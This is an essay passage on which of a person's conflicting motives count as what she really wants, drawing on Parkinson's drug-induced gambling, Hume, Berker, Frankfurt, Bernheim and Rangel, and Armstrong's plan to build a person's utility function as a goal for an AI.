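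A better reply is that the experiments mostly concern things people have had little reason to make up their minds about. No one has shown that swapping photographs can change a parent's preference for their own child. Even on Ariely and colleagues' account, someone whose limit for a bottle of wine could be anywhere from $5 to $30 would still refuse to pay $200. Larger preferences can last for decades. In 2005, Douglas Low and colleagues reviewed studies that followed people over time and found that interests in different kinds of work were already fairly stable in adolescence, became more so in the college years, and stayed that way into middle age.

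The poor reliability of laboratory tests of rationality also doesn't show that people's desires are unstable. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) examined data from more than 1,600 people and found that such tests do badly at distinguishing more rational people from less rational ones. They attribute this mainly to people being so similar, rather than to large errors in measuring each person. When people differ very little, even small errors can change how they rank.

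The importance of a choice is limited evidence that the preference behind it is settled, since elections matter and many of the Swedish voters still defended policies they had not originally supported. Familiarity may protect a preference better, but important choices don't always involve familiar things. The woman who turned down the job had known her friend for decades, but she had never lived abroad. She might have been quite certain that she wanted to stay with her friend without having a settled view of what the job was worth.

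The smoker's choice is more familiar to her. She has bought thousands of packets and tried to quit more than once, so she probably didn't make up either her craving or her wish to be rid of it when her doctor asked. There may be no settled answer to how many pleasant evenings she would give up for an extra year of life. But she could easily have wanted both to smoke and to quit for twenty years, and her sister would still have to decide what to do with the bank card.

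## Which motives count as what a person really wants

Suppose scientists learned exactly how the smoker's brain produces both her craving and her wish to quit. Her sister might hope that the causes would show which desire to respect. If someone had been slipping a drug into the smoker's tea that made her crave cigarettes, her sister would probably keep the bank card without hesitation. Medication causes similar cravings in some people with Parkinson's disease.

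### Parkinson's drugs and gambling

People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose dopamine, which the brain needs to control movement. Many take dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Psychiatric News' *Do Dopamine Agonists Spark Gambling Compulsion?* describes two such patients. George used to gamble at casinos about four times a year and never went over his limit. On the drug, he felt driven to go two or three times a week. He called the urge an "incredible compulsion", and it persisted even when he "logically knew it was time to quit". Derrick had never gambled before, but he started gambling online and lost $5,000 within a few months.

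They were two of the eleven patients in Dodd, Klos and colleagues (2005), *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease*. Nine of the eleven were taking pramipexole. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that in most cases the gambling began within three months of a patient starting a drug or raising the dose. When the dose was lowered, the gambling usually stopped at least as quickly, which one patient said was "like a light switch being turned off".

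Eleven patients are too few to show how common the problem is. The DOMINION study interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found that 13.6% had at least one of four compulsions: gambling (5.0%), buying (5.7%), sexual behaviour (3.5%) and binge eating (4.3%). According to Penn Medicine, where the lead author worked, 17.1% of patients taking dopamine agonists had at least one, compared with 6.9% of the rest. A drug manufacturer supported the study, but NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that the researchers picked clinic patients at random.

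These figures cover only compulsions present at the time of the interview. Over time, half of people taking Parkinson's drugs may develop impulse control problems, according to a study reported in the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). Patients may also hide the problem or not see it as one, and *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* cites evidence that they tend to underreport it.

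Some patients have compulsions without taking an agonist, so comparing percentages can't show that the drug made any particular person gamble. Timing is better evidence. If a man starts gambling when his dose goes up and stops when it comes down, his doctor has good reason to blame the drug.

Studies of learning suggest how the drug might do this. Newly diagnosed patients who have not yet had treatment learn normally from punishments but poorly from rewards. On dopamine agonists the pattern reverses, and they learn too much from rewards and too little from punishments. Suppose a patient keeps making a bet that is equally likely to win or lose him $10, so that on average it is worth nothing. His brain stores a value V for the bet and corrects it by 0.3 of the prediction error after a win, but by only 0.1 after a loss. On average, V stops changing when the two corrections balance:

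0.3 × (10 − V) = 0.1 × (V + 10)

This gives V = 5, so a worthless bet now seems worth $5 to him. If he learned equally from wins and losses, V would be 0. Swapping the two fractions, to represent a patient before treatment, gives V = −5. The numbers are invented, but they show how a drug could create an urge to gamble without changing what a patient believes about the odds.

### Is the desire his own?

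Even if this explanation is complete and correct, the many people who would say that a patient like George doesn't really want to gamble, and that it's just the drug, need a reason beyond the chemistry. They may be right, but the same drug can also support desires that nobody would disown. When one group of patients with compulsions stopped taking dopamine agonists, their compulsions improved but their apathy got worse. A patient on the drug might take up gambling and also go back to his neglected garden, then lose interest in both when he stops taking it. His wife might blame the drug for the gambling but see the gardening as her old husband coming back, even though the drug was responsible for both.

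New desires are often a person's own, as when someone discovers opera at sixty, so she can't rule out his desire to gamble just because it was new and he had always loved gardening. The urge to gamble may also not be entirely new. *Characteristics of behavioural addiction in Parkinson's disease patients* compares 32 patients who reported compulsions with 32 who didn't, matched for their total dose of medication. Those with compulsions more often reported seeking new sensations before they became ill. They could have been reinterpreting their past to fit their present behaviour, but another study found that genetic differences accounted for about 57% of the variation in who developed compulsions after starting treatment. The drug may partly bring out tendencies that were already there.

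George's resistance seems more important. He knew it was time to quit and went on anyway, so the urge conflicted with his judgement. But not every patient is like him. A clinician named Friedman told Psychiatric Times that patients who gamble compulsively on these drugs don't find their behaviour strange or see it as a problem. If resistance is what makes a desire alien, the drug gives George an alien desire and these patients a genuine one. Some people would accept that, but others would worry more about the man who is cheerfully losing his savings than about the one who is trying to stop.

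The best reason to discount the patient's desire to gamble may be that it rests on a miscalculation. His brain values the bet at $5 when it is worth nothing, which is an error if that value is an estimate of his winnings. But if he enjoys the excitement, an evening at the casino could be worth more to him than he wins. We would need to know what he wants from gambling before calling the value a mistake.

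### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. Similarly, a complete theory of the gambler's brain would describe what the drug does to his receptors, how he learns, and what he will do on Friday night. It would not imply that his wife should hide his credit cards. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that people shouldn't act on desires produced by faulty learning.

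Hume's point is about logical validity, and it doesn't show that the missing premise is doubtful. The argument "There is arsenic in the soup, so you shouldn't eat it" also leaves out a premise, but nobody would hesitate to accept that premise. Hume's gap matters only where the missing premise is open to dispute. It is open to dispute for the smoker, who has enjoyed many of her cigarettes and has known the risks for years, but it may hardly be for a patient who is horrified by his own gambling.

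We could avoid the gap by using "really wants" for whichever state explains most of what a person does, without implying anything about what anyone ought to do. Scientists could then discover what the gambler really wants, but his wife could accept their answer and still ask whether she should go along with it.

Vladimir Nesov made a closely related objection to Muehlhauser's hidden utility function, that what is true of a *descriptive* idealization doesn't easily carry over to a *normative* one. He said that people violate any set of axioms simply because they aren't formally flawless, so explaining the violations matters only when we are describing an idealized version of those people.

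A descriptive idealization leaves things out to make behaviour easier to explain. The smoker buys a packet on eight evenings out of ten, so if we treat the variation as noise and remove it, we get a woman who buys on all ten. This simplification might be useful to the shopkeeper, but it would be an absurd ideal for the smoker to live up to, because it treats the two evenings when she managed to walk past the shop as mistakes. Muehlhauser's idealization is more plausible because it removes habits and reflexes and keeps planning. But its plausibility comes from the thought that people *should* act on their plans, which his model of the brain doesn't include.

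Some economists and neuroscientists hope to avoid this problem by measuring utility directly in the brain. *(F)utility Exposed* (2022) argues that such attempts face severe difficulties, and that even an accurate measure could not directly inform judgements about people's welfare. An accurate measure could still inform those judgements indirectly. If we had already agreed that a cigarette is good for a smoker only to the extent that she enjoys it, a reliable measure of her enjoyment would be very useful.

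### Berker's argument

The philosopher Selim Berker has examined a prominent attempt to draw ethical conclusions from brain scans. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people while they considered moral dilemmas, including the two about the runaway trolley. "Personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push the man, produced more activity in areas linked to emotion, and "impersonal" ones, such as whether to divert the trolley, produced more in areas linked to reasoning. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer concluded that we should give less weight to the intuition that pushing the man is wrong.

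Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, raises some doubts about the data. Greene's team had reported that people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of the act in a personal dilemma and 5.0 seconds to reject it, which suggested that they had to overcome an emotion to approve. But the dilemmas included questions such as whether to push a hated boss off a building, which nearly everyone quickly rejected. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed such cases.

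Berker's main objection doesn't depend on the data, however. He thinks being emotional doesn't make an intuition unreliable, since emotions might be a good way to notice what matters. He also rejects the argument that emotions are rough shortcuts, because we can't say that a shortcut leads to the wrong moral answer unless we already know the right one. Saying that evolution gave us the intuition doesn't help either, because evolution presumably shaped our capacity for reasoning too.

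Greene and Singer's better argument is that the intuition responds to whether the harm is "up close and personal", which they consider morally irrelevant. They reached that judgment by thinking about ethics, since no scan shows that closeness is irrelevant. Berker points out that their argument would be just as good without any mention of emotion. He concludes that attempts to draw moral conclusions from these results either rely on a bad inference or appeal to a moral intuition that makes the results unnecessary.

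We can construct a similar argument about the smoker:

1. Her evening purchases come from a habit system that responds to the sight of the shop.
2. The sight of the shop has no bearing on what she really wants.
3. So her evening purchases don't show what she really wants.

The argument would be just as strong if its first premise were only that she buys cigarettes when she sees the shop, which her sister could find out by following her home. The second premise is the controversial one, and the scanner provides no evidence about it. Berker adds that even if emotional intuitions respond to something irrelevant, the opposing intuitions may fail to respond to something relevant, such as the difference between one person's life and another's. The smoker's planning on Sunday could be similarly flawed if it leaves out how much she enjoys smoking with her friends.

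The argument is weaker when applied to desires. What the smoker wants depends at least partly on her brain, whereas whether it is wrong to push the man doesn't depend on the brain of the person judging. So brain data can be direct evidence about which desires the smoker has and how strong they are. We also sometimes have the independent check that Berker says is missing in ethics. If a stored value is an estimate of future reward, we can compare it with the actual reward, as with the animal and the poisoned cheese.

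Berker allows neuroscience an indirect role in ethics. Suppose that a brain area that is active when people make an obvious mistake in logic is also active when they have a certain moral intuition. We might then look for the same mistake in the intuition. If we found it, the mistake would be our reason to reject the intuition, and the scan would only have helped us find it. He compares this to a friend who suggests trying a particular theorem in a proof, because the finished proof doesn't depend on the friend's advice.

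Scans could contribute more in the gambler's case. He can't tell by reflection that he learns three times as much from wins as from losses, so an experiment may be the only way to find out. The argument for discounting his desire would then need that result as a premise. But it would also need a second premise, that a desire stemming from this kind of error shouldn't count. So Berker's objection applies to the question of which desires have authority, but not to which desires a person has.

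### Standards inside the person

Perhaps the missing premise can come from the person's own views. George already thinks he should stop gambling, and this is as much a fact about him as his urge to gamble. If a person's own standards settle which of her desires count, a complete description of her would include the answer.

In his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt found such standards in people's desires about their own desires. Someone might want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In Frankfurt's example, a therapist who treats addicts wants to crave their drug so that he can understand them better, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take it. Someone with a *second-order volition* also wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

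Frankfurt describes three addicts. The *unwilling* addict wants the drug, but he also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own will moved him. The *willing* addict is happy to be addicted. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, doesn't care which desire he acts on. George seems to be an unwilling addict, while Friedman's patients sound more like the other two.

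*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* considers Frankfurt's unwilling addict alongside cases of deep brain stimulation, in which doctors send a current through electrodes in the brain. On the second day after surgery, one patient, a 64-year-old man with Parkinson's disease, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression varied with the strength of the current. Under Frankfurt's theory, the urge to steal towels was not really his if he was appalled by what he was doing. If it didn't bother him, the theory gives no reason to say that, even though the current would be doing the same thing in both cases.

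A drug or an electrode could also change a person's second-order desires. Suppose that before starting treatment, a patient signs a statement asking his doctor to reduce the dose if he ever begins to gamble, even if he objects. A year later he is gambling, enjoys it, and objects. The doctor might follow the statement because the patient signed it before the drug affected him. But when he signed it, he had untreated Parkinson's disease, which may have dulled his interest in all rewards. Both the earlier and the later standards were his own, and his brain was not working perfectly when he formed either of them.

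In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are just more desires, which is also a problem for Lewis. If third-order desires must back them, fourth-order desires must back those, and so on. Frankfurt had tried to stop this regress by saying that when someone identifies *decisively* with a desire, it makes no sense to ask for approval at any higher level. But a drug could make a patient decisive, and someone who never questions her desires may only be incurious.

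Frankfurt's view works best when the person herself is deciding. If George accepts that he should stop, he doesn't have to derive this from facts about his brain, because he already holds the standard. His wife needs only the modest premise that she should help him live by his own standards, which may be enough in his case. If his standards conflicted, or changed with each dose, she would need a further premise about which ones to follow. Ku's program, which works out a person's rational values from her higher-order standards, also needs such a premise.

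We could also avoid the problem by redefining desire. Railton thought that philosophers could offer *reforming definitions*, which replace a word's ordinary meaning with a clearer one that serves most of the same purposes. Biologists were right to stop counting whales as fish, for example, because a narrower idea of a fish explained more. We could similarly define "desire" as whatever state is most important in the best science of motivation. Nobody could then object that scientists had found something other than desire.

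But more than one new definition could fit the same science. If a person's real desires are the states that drive his learning, the gambler really wants to gamble. If they are what a fully informed version of him would want him to want, he probably doesn't. Science can rule out a definition that refers to nothing in the brain, but both of these could refer to something. To choose between them, we have to ask what we need the idea of desire for. A scientist may need it to explain behaviour, but the gambler's wife needs it to decide how to help him. Railton didn't leave everything to science either, since he thought that nothing could be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to her even when she was rational and well informed.

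When machines could first keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, doctors faced a similar choice between defining death by the heart and defining it by the brain. They needed to know a lot about both organs, but no further discovery about either would have settled which definition to use. They had good reasons for the definition they adopted. Someone who redefines desire, or follows Frankfurt, may also have good reasons, but she is adopting one answer to the question of which motives count.

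### Ranking without a theory of true desires

Economists often have to advise governments before philosophers agree. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for people whose choices are inconsistent, without deciding what they truly want. They describe each choice by the set of available options, X, and the conditions, d, such as the time of day or the order in which she sees the options. C(X, d) is what she is willing to choose in that situation. Then:

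x ranks above y if and only if y is never in C(X, d) when x and y are both in X

Suppose the smoker can have a packet of cigarettes, nicotine gum or nothing, and chooses as follows:

| Options | At the shop at six | At home on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Packet, gum or nothing | Packet | Gum |
| Packet or gum | Packet | Gum |
| Packet or nothing | Packet | Nothing |
| Gum or nothing | Gum | Gum |

She never chooses to have nothing when gum is available, so gum ranks above having nothing. The packet of cigarettes can't be ranked against gum or nothing, because she chooses it at the shop and rejects it at home. An economist could therefore recommend that the shop stock gum, but couldn't say whether it should stop selling her cigarettes.

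This ranking can never go in a circle. Suppose the packet ranked above gum, gum above nothing, and nothing above the packet. If she were offered all three, she could not choose any of them, because another option would always rank above it. But she has to choose one, since walking away counts as choosing nothing.

The drawback of this safety is that the more inconsistent people are, the less we can learn about them from the criterion. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard suspect choices. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the cars are coming from the right. Nobody thinks these visitors want to be hit. They have misunderstood their options, and evidence about attention, including from neuroscience, could show this without anyone judging what is good for them.

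If we discard the smoker's choices at the shop, gum ranks first, then nothing, then the packet. If we discard her choices at home, the packet ranks first, then gum, then nothing. So the ranking depends on which choices we treat as suspect. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) argued that cues linked with a drug can make the brain exaggerate how rewarding the drug will be, which is a reason to suspect her choices at the shop. But her choices at home may be suspect too, because on Sunday she may underestimate how bad the craving will be and how much she enjoys smoking with her friends. If a bad forecast is enough to disqualify a choice, we may have to discard both sets of choices, which would leave us with no ranking.

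The rule for discarding choices also assumes that choices based on a misunderstanding shouldn't count, which is a normative judgment. Almost everyone accepts this for the visitors in Britain. The rule is less helpful for a smoker who knows what is in cigarettes and what they will do to her, and who expects to enjoy them only a little.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

According to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, much of this kind of economics relies on a model in which each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they show in behaviour. On this model, correcting for the shell would reveal what the person really wants. Infante and colleagues object that psychologists have found no such agent, and that economists have not explained what mental process would give it consistent preferences.

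In one example, people in a cafeteria tend to take whichever food is at the front. A customer takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. He may know everything relevant about both foods and reason perfectly well, but feel more like eating cake when it is the first thing he sees. Better reasoning wouldn't tell him how much he ought to feel like cake, so although an economist might say that one of these choices must be a mistake, he may have no underlying preference for the display to distort.

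This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that the smoker, or anyone else, would have one complete and consistent ranking once all mistakes were removed. It is less of a problem for Bernheim and Rangel's basic criterion, which would leave cake and fruit unranked. The objection also doesn't show that people never make mistakes. The visitor who looks the wrong way has made one, and we can say so without supposing that he has a rational agent inside him.

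Sugden himself thinks economists should give up trying to satisfy people's true preferences and instead favour arrangements that give people more opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want. This works well for the cafeteria, which can sell both foods, but less well for the smoker, who gave away her bank card to have fewer opportunities on Monday.

### Putting a utility function together

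Armstrong's theorem is that behaviour alone can't identify a person's desires. In his 2019 plan, *Research Agenda v0.9*, he set out to build a utility function from what goes on in a person's head, to serve as a goal for an AI. He acknowledges that the plan relies on a normative assumption, that the comparisons people make in their own mental models count as their preferences.

The plan starts with *partial preferences*. A person has a partial preference when she imagines two situations that differ in one respect and finds one better, leaving out nearly everything else about the world. The smoker might imagine climbing the stairs with and without a cough, or an evening with her friends with and without a cigarette. For the many comparisons she hasn't considered, Armstrong would add the answers she would give to brief hypothetical questions. He wants the questions to be brief so that asking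 them doesn't change her values.

Armstrong's method weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it. Her preferences about her own preferences, which Armstrong calls *meta-preferences*, can then raise or lower these weights. Finally, the method puts the preferences on a common scale and combines them into a single utility function. It separately handles preferences about what kind of person to be, so that it can't easily trade away her identity for gains elsewhere.

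Suppose the smoker has only two partial preferences about tonight's packet. Her craving gives it a value of 1 and has a weight of 3, while her concern for her health gives it a value of −1 and has a weight of 2. The total is 3 − 2 = 1, in favour of the packet. She also wishes that her cravings had less influence over her. If this meta-preference reduces the craving's weight to 1, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, against the packet. If it reduces the weight only to 2.5, the total is 0.5, still in favour of the packet. Her wish is a fact about her brain, but someone has to decide how much it should reduce the craving's weight.

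Armstrong accepts that his method involves many choices of this kind, and that different reasonable versions would produce different utility functions. He wants a function that captures enough of what a person cares about to avoid a terrible outcome, rather than the one true function. This goal is more modest than Ku's, and his method doesn't need the centuries of reflection that Christiano allows, during which a person's values might drift far from where they began. But it also gives the person less chance to discover that their present standards are mistaken.

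A roughly correct function could still be unsafe. The smoker can compare only the futures she can imagine, whereas a powerful AI would search all the futures it could bring about. It might find one that nobody had thought of, which scored slightly higher than the rest but which she would have considered horrible. One precaution would be to rank every future she can't imagine below the ones she can. That would prevent many disasters, but it would also rule out any improvement to her life that hasn't occurred to her.
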